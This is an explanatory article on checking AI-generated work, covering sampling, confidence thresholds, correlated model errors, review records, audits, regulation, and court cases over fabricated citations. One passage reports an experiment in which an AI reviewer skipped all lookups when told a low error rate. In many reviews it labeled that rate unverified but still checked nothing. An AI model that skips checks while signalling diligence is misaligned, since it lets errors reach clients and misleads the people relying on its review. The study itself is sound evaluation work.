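| All 2,000 | 400 | 18 | 580 |
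| 1,000 at random | 200 | 39 | 590 |
| The 1,000 least confident | 200 | 25 | 450 |

The formula counts only 10 of the 25 escaped errors, because Zhu and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right. A vendor could also truthfully quote either 0.5% or 1% as the error rate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against confusing the two. The 1% is the relevant rate for a client who receives a summary that no reviewer has read.

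The error rate can climb quickly as a firm lowers the confidence score an answer needs to skip human review. In a small example from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a model answered 62 of 100 test items correctly. Of the 50 answers with the highest confidence scores, 47 were right. Only six of the next 25 were right, so releasing the top 75 answers without review, rather than the top 50, would have let through 22 errors instead of three.

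### Setting the threshold

A firm has to choose the threshold using one set of cases and test it on another. Otherwise the threshold will reflect chance features of the first set. For example, if the highest-scoring wrong summary in a pilot scored 83, a manager could set the threshold at 84 and report that no errors got past it, even though the next wrong summary might score 90.

Pilots also tend to be too small to set a reliable confidence threshold. At a 3% error rate, 200 summaries contain about six wrong ones, so the threshold depends on the scores those six happened to receive. By the clean-sample formula, the firm needs to check 299 summaries that scored above the threshold, and find no errors, to show that fewer than 1% of those it passes are wrong.

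A model's confidence score may be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that models often overstated their confidence, and Kamath and colleagues, who found that raw confidence became unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. A confidence threshold that works for leases may therefore fail for loan agreements.

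Asking a model to recheck its own answer can produce a better confidence score on some tasks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared such self-checks with scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. When a small model, Qwen-7B, passed 80% of its answers to the ARC-Challenge science questions, self-checking cut the error rate among them from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, self-checking cut the rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another probability score did better without any self-check.

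### How much checking confidence scores save

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured the saving on six financial services workflows, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling balances. Four AI models did each task in three configurations. The first only did the task. The second also had to cite a source passage, state its confidence and decline to answer if the document gave no support. The third added a self-check against the source. With three runs each, this produced 5,093 scored elements, such as a single extracted fee.

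Ahuja then calculated the review burden, the share of elements a person must check to keep the remaining errors at or below 1% of all elements. He set each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Review burden | Error limit held | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
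| With self-check added | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain version needs full review because a reviewer has no scores to sort by. Adding citations and confidence scores halves the amount of review, while the self-check saves only another five percentage points and takes nearly twice as long. Ahuja writes that only the self-checking version exceeded the error limit, but his table shows that the version with just citations and confidence scores also exceeded it, in three of 20 cases. A firm that relied on either version would have exceeded its limit 15% to 20% of the time.

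Ahuja's calculation evidently treats every reviewed element as correct, since the plain version always met the limit. If reviewers found only 70% of errors, as in the invented example, full review would reduce the plain version's error rate from 3.8% to about 1.1%. The limit also applies to elements rather than documents, so with twelve fields per fund document, about 11% of the documents could contain a mistake.

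The saving would probably be smaller on real documents. Four of the six workflows used synthetic documents, which Ahuja says are cleaner than real ones. In the version with citations and confidence, correct elements scored higher than wrong ones about 63% of the time on average, below his own standard of 70%. For summaries of real filings, the figure was only 52% across configurations, where chance would give 50%. The paper is by one independent researcher and uses a modest sample, so its 49% is better treated as a first estimate than as a planning figure.

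Ahuja also warns that choosing thresholds with hindsight understates the burden by a factor of about 2.7. That factor comes from the plain version, which had no scores to set a threshold on. For the version with citations and confidence scores, hindsight understates the burden by a factor of only about 1.2 (40% instead of 49%).

### When an AI reviewer stops looking

A firm can also have a second model check the draft. Lijo tested a version of Anthropic's Claude as a reviewer of one-page briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. He planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

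Lijo's model of checking predicts that effort rises gradually with the error rate. But when the AI reviewer was given the true rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. It usually checked nothing at an error rate of 2% and checked everything at 10% or above. A partial check would have had some value, since one lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

In another test, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure, but Lijo told the reviewing model that the error rate was 3% when it was actually 30%. The model made no lookups for 29 of the briefs and missed nine wrong figures, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. When told the true rate, it missed none. When Lijo gave the 3% rate but told the model to treat it as unverified, 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model labeled the rate unverified but checked nothing.

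In these tests, whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The firm could therefore leave the error rate out of the reviewer's instructions, or use ordinary software to require a lookup for every figure. When Lijo's reviewer had no information about the drafter, it checked every line of all 20 briefs. But the experiment used only one reviewer model and planted errors that a lookup could expose. It doesn't show that an AI reviewer would recognise a misread clause after opening the contract.

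### Errors that models share

A second model adds little if it misreads the same clause as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders also overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

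Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases if their errors were unrelated, but in about 4.8% if the correlation were 0.56. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

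The formula for clustered samples also works for a panel of judges. Ten smaller judges in the same study, with an average correlation of 0.21, provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The three leading models provided about as much as 1.4. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more varied, but the mixed panel's majority vote was more accurate than that of the three leading models on one dataset and less accurate on another.

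*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a two-stage system in which a cheap model grades everything and a language model handles the doubtful cases. Language models repeated 96% of the errors about which the cheap model, Jev, was most confident. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about 50%. The two-stage system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, so its main benefit was lower cost. The right answers were human ratings, and the raters sometimes disagreed, so some of the shared errors may reflect a different reading of the rating scale.

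Self-checking is even weaker. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even when the source was hidden. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias toward answers from the same model family and recommends using a dissimilar model as the checker. A repeat review by the same model can still have some value. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that such reviews shared only 52.2% of their findings.

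For the invented firm, agreement between two models is a poor reason to skip a human check, because the models share some errors. Disagreement is more useful. If one model gives the notice period as 30 days and the other gives it as 90, a person can check the contract to see which is right.

### Checks that need no judgment

Ordinary software can do some checks, and it doesn't share a language model's tendency to miss certain errors. Zhu and colleagues' system rejects any extracted value if its supporting quotation doesn't appear in the source. A program at the invented firm could confirm that clause 14.2 exists and contains the quoted words, or recalculate five years of rent. These checks cost almost nothing, so the firm can run them on every summary.

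Automated citation checks produce false alarms. Ahuja found that 20% of apparent citation failures came from converting the filings to another format. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools for detecting invented academic references. The tools often gave useful warnings but also misread references and relied on databases with gaps. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) therefore recommends that a person look at any reference that fails, instead of rejecting it automatically.

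*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* says automated tools are unreliable at judging whether a real source supports a claim. Omissions are also difficult to detect, since a program finds only the missing terms that someone thought to list. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and language models had more trouble noticing a missing premise in an argument than a contradiction or an invented fact. If software checks the clause numbers and arithmetic, reviewers can spend more of their 12 minutes on meaning and omissions.

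### Correcting an AI grader with a human sample

An AI grader can read all 2,000 summaries, but the share it flags may be well above or below the true error rate. A small random sample of human checks can correct this, using a method called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula. For an error rate it becomes:

Corrected error rate = share flagged in the whole batch − (share flagged in the sample − share wrong in the sample)

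Suppose the grader flags 70 of the 2,000 summaries, or 3.5%, as wrong. A reviewer then checks 200 random summaries without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader flagged seven of these, and the reviewer finds that five of the seven are wrong. She also finds one wrong summary that the grader passed, so six of the 200, or 3%, are wrong. The grader's rate for the sample was 3.5%, which is half a percentage point too high. Subtracting that error from the grader's rate for the whole batch gives a corrected estimate of 3%, or 60 wrong summaries.

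Without the grader, the six errors in her sample would also have given an estimate of 3%, but the margin of error would have been 2.4 percentage points either way instead of roughly 1.7. Because the grader has already judged every summary, the firm only needs to estimate how the grader's verdicts differ from the reviewer's, and they differed on only three of the 200. The firm would need about 390 human checks to get the narrower margin without the grader.

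A poor grader can make this simple estimate worse. If the grader had disagreed with the reviewer on eight of the 200 summaries, the margin would have been about 2.8 points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses a newer version of the method that gives a weak grader less weight. By his rule of thumb, a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The squared correlation in the example is about 0.58.

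An AI grader that agrees closely with people still needs the correction. Arawjo found that for many common measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because a consistent grader produces too little random noise to mask a small bias. His software requires at least 15 human labels, but a firm with rare errors needs many more. At an error rate of 3%, a random sample of 15 summaries contains no errors about 63% of the time.

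As with any sample, the corrected rate will still be too low if the reviewer misses errors.

### Errors that AI flags miss

A checker that sees only the case file can't find an error that leaves no trace in it. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this problem for the main US food-assistance programme in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or higher, so many states want staff to check cases before payment. An AI system could flag wages that don't match a payslip but would miss income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

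The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit. Reviewing AI flags alone brought 19 of them below it. Ordinary review of the cases that a statistical model ranked as riskiest brought 25 below the limit, and combining the two methods brought 26 below. Where ordinary review and the combined method both succeeded, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much.

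These results come from assumptions, not from a working AI system. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file. He also assumed that staff take 5 minutes to check a flag and correct 80% of the real errors they check. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Much of the cost difference follows from those numbers, but combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when he varied them. The result for AI alone was less stable, ranging from 14 to 27 jurisdictions depending on which errors the system could detect.

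The advantage of ordinary review also depends partly on the simulation's assumption that a successful check corrects every error in that part of the case, including undisclosed income. In practice, a reviewer would probably have to question the applicant or consult other records to find such income. Similarly, if nobody at the invented firm uploads an amendment to a contract, a reviewer who reads only the file will miss it.

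In Washington, D.C., combined review removed 55% of the wrongly paid money, just short of the 57% needed to meet the target. One reason is that staff in the simulation resolved only the flags in each case, so any unflagged errors remained. The same could happen at the invented firm if a reviewer opened a summary only to settle a flagged date and didn't notice that the liability cap was missing.

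## What evidence shows that the checks were done?

A firm can show that its checks were done by recording what each reviewer opened, found and changed, and by regularly testing whether the reviews catch errors. An approval alone is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer can approve a contract without reading it.

### The rule, the working arrangement and the record

Many firms state in their AI policies that a person will review every output. An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes legal commentary, distinguishes this written rule from the process for carrying it out and from the evidence that the process worked.

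At the hypothetical firm, the rule is one sentence in a policy. To carry it out, the firm has four reviewers, each with 100 hours available, access to the contracts, and authority to reject drafts. It also has software that blocks unapproved summaries from being sent. The evidence that the checks were done is whatever records the firm keeps of each review.

A firm can keep a rule requiring review after working conditions have stopped supporting it. The Mondaq article gives the example of a reviewer who has the power to reject outputs but whose employer expects her to clear several hundred by the end of the day. If a firm has careful reviewers but keeps no records, its clients are well protected for now, but the firm can't prove it and may not notice if the reviews get worse.

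### How auditors test a control

Auditors test a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness separately. For the invented firm's review, the tests might look like this:

| | Question | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Would the review catch material errors if a competent person followed the procedure? | Compare the procedure with the kinds of error the AI makes | Reviewers see the summary but not the contract |
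| Implementation | Does the review exist in practice? | Follow one summary from draft to client, and try to send another without approval | The software sends unapproved summaries after 24 hours |
| Operating effectiveness | Did the review work throughout the period? | Inspect the records for a random sample from the whole period, and repeat some of the reviews | Reviewers checked carefully in January but approved whole batches in March |

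A demonstration can show a visiting client that the review process exists, but not whether reviewers followed it on a particular busy day.

The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the audit profession, addresses the same problem in company accounts, where a manager may review the figures for unexpected differences. It advises that confirming that the manager signed off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. The auditor has to examine how the manager identified and investigated the differences and what she concluded, and can't rely on management's answers alone. Even auditors have found this difficult, and PCAOB staff (2013) listed the testing of management reviews among the areas where inspectors had frequently found significant deficiencies.

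The clean-sample formula works for reviews as well as for summaries. If an auditor picks 59 of the year's reviews at random and finds that the reviewer followed the procedure in every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that reviewers departed from it in no more than 5% of the year's reviews. But a reviewer can follow every step and still misread a clause, so the firm has to measure separately how often reviewers catch errors.

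### A useful review record

A good review record lets someone else see what the reviewer did and repeat it. An entry at the invented firm might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Summary 0417, supply agreement; AI draft on file as version 1 |
| Model | Model version 4.2, instructions version 11 |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 3, contracts solicitor |
| Sources opened | Signed contract (38 pages), amendment of 3 March |
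| Terms located | Notice p. 17, renewal p. 5, liability cap p. 22, five others |
| Errors found | Summary gives 30 days' notice, contract requires 90; summary omits automatic renewal |
| Changes made | Corrected both in version 2 |
| Time | 6 October, 10.42 to 10.55 |
| Approval | Approved version 2 at 10.56 |

The firm needs to keep the original AI draft because a second reviewer who sees only the corrected version can't tell what the first reviewer started with. The version numbers of the model and instructions let the firm find every summary that a faulty update may have affected. The approval has to refer to a specific version of the summary, because if a colleague later asks the AI to shorten it, nobody has approved the text that the client receives.

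The form asks for page numbers so that the reviewer will open the contract, but she can copy them from the summary if the AI already links each statement to a page. In that case, the form should also ask for something the summary doesn't contain, such as the page of a listed term that the AI left out.

Software can automatically record the versions, the documents opened and the times. This takes no effort from the reviewer, and these entries are harder to invent afterwards than those on a form she fills in herself.

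### A useful sampling record

With a sample test, the main danger is that someone influences which outputs go into the sample or what counts as an error. The record should therefore make it possible to draw the same sample again:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All 2,000 summaries drafted in September; total matches the register of contracts received |
| Sample size | 60, fixed on 24 September |
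| Selection | Computer drew 60 numbers on 1 October; random seed on file |
| Definition of error | Any mistake the client or responsible lawyer would insist on correcting, including omission of any of eight listed terms |
| Method | Reviewer lists the terms from the contract before opening the summary |
| Results | 2 wrong: 0233 (notice period) and 1518 (no liability cap); no substitutions |
| Estimate | 3.3% wrong, upper limit 10.2%, before correction for missed errors |
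| Follow-up | Corrected both; checked all 45 contracts on the same template as 1518 and found 3 more summaries without the cap |

The random seed is the starting number the computer uses to generate its selection. With the seed and the numbered list, anyone can draw the same 60 summaries and see whether somebody swapped one for an easier case. The firm should fix the seed in advance. Otherwise a manager could discard an unwelcome sample and draw another, and at an error rate of 3% he would get a sample without errors after about six tries on average.

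The firm checks the list of summaries it samples from against the register of contracts because a sample can't represent summaries missing from the list, such as those a lawyer generated and emailed outside the usual system. The firm leaves the three extra errors from the follow-up out of the estimate because it found them by searching where it expected errors.

### Testing the reviewers

Even an honest review record doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed. A colleague can estimate the number by repeating a random sample of her reviews without seeing her conclusions, but this takes more work than one might expect.

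If the invented firm's reviewers find 70% of the errors, 18 of the 2,000 reviewed summaries are still wrong. A colleague who repeats 60 of the reviews has about a 58% chance of finding no errors. If the reviewers had read nothing, she would still have about a 16% chance of finding none, so a clean result is only mildly reassuring. She can learn more by checking the page numbers the reviewers recorded. Sixty entries with eight page numbers each give her 480 to look up, so a reviewer who made them up would have little chance of hiding it.

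Planting errors is a much faster way to measure detection than having a colleague repeat reviews, because the colleague would have to repeat nearly 1,700 to come across 50 genuine errors. Even so, 50 planted errors are too few to rank individual reviewers. If the firm divides them among four reviewers, each gets about 12, and someone who normally finds 70% could easily find anywhere from 6 to 11. But a reviewer who finds none of the 12 almost certainly isn't reading the work.

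Rejection rates are hard to interpret on their own. A reviewer who handles 500 summaries a month should find 10 or 11 wrong ones. She will reject nothing in a week of 125 summaries about 7% of the time, but a whole month without rejections would be extremely suspicious. If a better model has cut the error rate to 0.3%, however, a careful reviewer will reject nothing in about one month out of three. The firm therefore needs to compare the rejections with a separate estimate of the error rate, such as one from a sample test. It should also count only material errors, since a reviewer who knows her manager is watching the rate can raise it by rewriting clumsy sentences.

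Review times can show that a review was inadequate, but they can't show that it was good. A reviewer who approves the summary of a 40-page contract after 20 seconds hasn't checked it, but a reviewer who has the summary open for 12 minutes may have spent that time on the phone.

Average review times can also hide very short reviews. If half of the reviews take 1 minute and half take 23, the average is 12 minutes, which looks reasonable. It is better to look at the spread of times and at whether long contracts take longer to review than short ones.

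### What review times revealed at Cigna

The best-known example of such records comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, reported on a system called PXDX that Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. It compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses, and flagged claims that didn't match. According to former employees, company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. PXDX predated today's language models, but the doctors had much the same role as people who approve AI drafts.

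Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that it took 10 seconds to submit 50 cases.

Even without the timings, the number of cases shows how short the reviews must have been. One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor doing only this for eight hours every weekday would have had about 10 seconds per claim. The figures came from a spreadsheet that Cigna compiled every month to show how fast its medical directors were clearing these cases. The company was therefore already collecting evidence about the reviews, though apparently to measure productivity.

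One of the denial letters, for a $350 vitamin D test, carried a medical director's signature. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so a low number of complaints would have been poor evidence that its decisions were right.

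Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The timings can't show how many denials were wrong, since some claims may have been plainly ineligible.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims and let the case proceed. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment.

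The claims against Cigna for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) attributes this to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. A firm that promises human review in writing can therefore face legal risk if it doesn't keep that promise. The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. In *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), a joint filing from August, both sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time.

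### What regulators require

Courts and audit regulators have rules for their own professions. Among the broader rules, *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has the most practical list. It concerns AI decisions about people, so it wouldn't normally cover contract summaries, but most of it would suit them too.

The ICO expects an organisation to document its sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance before it tests a system. The organisation should give reviewers manageable caseloads, report test results to senior management, and have a way to re-review decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

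The ICO also asks organisations to log every decision that a reviewer overrides, with the reasons. It separately asks them to log review decisions and what the reviewer considered in reaching them. This is important because a log of overrides alone would leave out everything the reviewer approved, including any missed errors.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a more basic failure in its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026). Purolea, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA found that the company had broken an existing manufacturing rule by failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output.

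According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the FDA had never before cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet these duties. But inspectors also found insects and filth in Purolea's building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

The letter also states that Purolea distributed its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, a step the law requires. The company told inspectors it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. To find this omission, a reviewer would have had to start from the regulations instead of the agent's documents.

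Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Such a design makes a real review possible but doesn't prove that one took place. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. These duties usually won't apply to a tool that summarises commercial contracts.

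Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. A summary that the invented firm sends to one client isn't published, but the duty would probably cover an article on its website about a new employment law. The transitional period until 2 December 2026 applies only to the separate duty to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, for systems already on the market (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

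The European Commission has also issued guidelines, which are not binding but will influence enforcement. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. Its website now describes them as adopted. According to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, the review must be substantive and include fact-checking, and superficial or automated checks don't count. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

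An organisation can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission (2026) published in June. At the Commission's latest count, 219 organisations had signed the section that covers published text. Media companies that use the exception can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories that use it must name who holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but the code expressly doesn't require them to document individual reviews.

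That spares small publishers a good deal of paperwork, but a policy and a name won't show a regulator whether anyone checked the facts in a particular article. A publisher that relies on the exception would be wise to keep at least the approved version and a short note of what the reviewer checked.

### What record-keeping costs

If each entry takes the reviewer two minutes, the invented firm spends an extra 67 hours a month on records. Full review saved it only 20 hours compared with no review, so 36 seconds of form-filling per summary would cancel that saving. To offset the 67 hours, the records would have to raise the detection rate from 70% to about 81%. This is conceivable if reviewers have to look up eight terms in the contract to complete the form, but unlikely if they only have to tick eight boxes.

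Reviewers can also come to fill in any form without thinking. They may paste the same comment into every entry, or leave a document open until an acceptable time has passed. Managers make this more likely if they treat review times as a target. The Mondaq article acknowledges that a well-documented process can still be ineffective, and recommends keeping records in proportion to the risk.

The firm could have software log versions and times for all 2,000 summaries and ask for full entries only on high-stakes contracts. Each month, it could also pick another 100 approved summaries at random and ask the reviewer to point out two of the key terms in each contract. These spot checks would take five hours a month at three minutes each, and they would give her a reason to open every contract, since she wouldn't know which summaries would be picked.

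## How do lawyers check AI work?

Before lawyers file a brief, they have to check every citation in it. When they search a million documents for a lawsuit, they can't read them all, so software sorts the documents and the lawyers test a random sample of the ones it set aside.

A brief leaves less room for error than a document search. A brief might cite 50 authorities, and a lawyer can lose her credibility over a single invented case. A document search only has to be reasonable and proportionate to the dispute, so the parties can accept some missed documents, as long as they know roughly how many.

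### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments have a proper basis in law, as far as she can tell after a reasonable inquiry. Many state courts have similar rules. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, explaining that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

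The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing professional duties apply to generative AI. A lawyer must understand the tool's limits, protect any client information she puts into it, and sometimes tell the client she is using it. Before filing anything, she must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and a failure to cite controlling authority. Partners must set clear policies and supervise the people who use AI. A firm that bills by the hour may charge for the time it spends reviewing a draft, but not for the time AI saved.

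The opinion is only advisory, and it lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. In one example, similar to the invented firm, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how large that set should be. At the invented firm, a test of 60 summaries would contain no errors about 16% of the time, and a partner who relied on that result would then send out 60 wrong summaries a month.

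Some courts have added explicit rules on verification. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a US state that amended its rules to require filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

Other judges impose a requirement after something has gone wrong. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2025) dealt with a motion from a man representing himself, who had cited some authorities that did not support his points. The Delaware Court of Chancery then issued its *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*. According to Ropes & Gray's summary, the certificate must identify the sections that AI created and confirm that a person has reviewed the filing for accuracy, including its citations. In *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*, Wright (2025) responded in much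 the same way to two briefs in another Delaware case.

A certificate adds little to Rule 11, since someone willing to sign a brief without checking it may sign the certificate just as readily. But the signer has to answer a specific question about AI when filing, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody thought about it.

Courts outside the United States also expect lawyers to check each reference. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients there for two years. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), she had cited nonexistent cases, made-up paragraphs from genuine judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The court held that she should have checked every reference and argument against an authoritative source such as its own database. It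 added that even a "cursory" search would have exposed many of the errors.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable US law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. According to Legal Cheek, the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

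Nine days after the filing, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge in a letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026). He wrote that the firm's lawyers can use generative AI only after they complete two training modules, and that the firm tracks who has done so. They learn in training to "trust nothing and verify everything", and under the office manual they must check every answer and citation independently.

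Nobody had followed those rules for this motion. The firm also has a procedure for reviewing citations that applies whether or not a lawyer used AI. That review missed both the AI errors and other mistakes that seem to have been at least partly human.

Dietderich didn't say who reviewed the citations, which sources they opened or how long they took. In an auditor's terms, the letter has plenty of evidence about the design of the firm's controls but almost none about their operation, except that both failed on the same document.

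A schedule attached to the letter lists the mistakes by paragraph in 42 entries, half for the motion and half for five other filings in the case. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) describes wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cases. The firm found the mistakes in the other five filings only when it reviewed everything again. It believes people made those mistakes, and most are clerical, such as a reference to the wrong paragraph of a declaration.

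The motion had so many errors that even a small check could have found one. The last correction is in paragraph 60. If the motion ended there, a partner who compared five random paragraphs with their sources would have picked at least one of the 21 faulty ones about 89% of the time. A single false quotation would have been reason enough to hold the motion back and check everything again, though finding no errors in the sample would not have justified filing it.

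Above the Law recommends that a junior lawyer print out the cases and check the brief against them line by line, and that a more senior colleague then do the same. Two readers tend to miss the same errors, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but this matters less for volume numbers and quotations, which anyone can compare with the source. The second check is less likely to catch a misreading of a correctly quoted case.

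### How a false description survived a correction

In January 2026 Richard Rollo, a partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* after using generative AI to draft and condense some of its arguments. Five days later, the other side pointed out invented citations, quotations and legal propositions. The next day Rollo blamed a paralegal's oversight and filed a corrected brief. He had removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but left inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

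Vice Chancellor Will noted in her July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, nearly always have financial interests aligned with those of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not state that principle.

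A reviewer who only confirmed that *Perconti* exists would have approved that sentence. Removing quotation marks also makes an error harder to find, because a reviewer can search a judgment for quoted words in seconds but must read the judgment to check a description.

Rollo complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer had submitted false citations. She ordered him to explain under oath who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases the checkers had used, and whether their edits had reached the final brief. He also had to say whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. A firm that kept the kind of review record described earlier could answer most of these questions from its files.

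In November the court fined Rollo $2,500, which he had to pay personally. Krebs (2026), in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*, reports that the court found he had not taken enough care to verify the brief. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) adds that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was testing a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations for him. The court accepted that lawyers routinely delegate this work, but held that they remain responsible for it. Whoever signs a brief must ensure that someone has read the authorities it cites and that those authorities support it.

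Under the Delaware rule, a firm shares responsibility for its partners' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. The court looked to Opinion 512, among other sources, and found that this firm had made reasonable efforts, so it did not sanction the firm. The firm had banned unapproved AI tools in 2023, adopted a policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and trained over 200 employees by January 2026.

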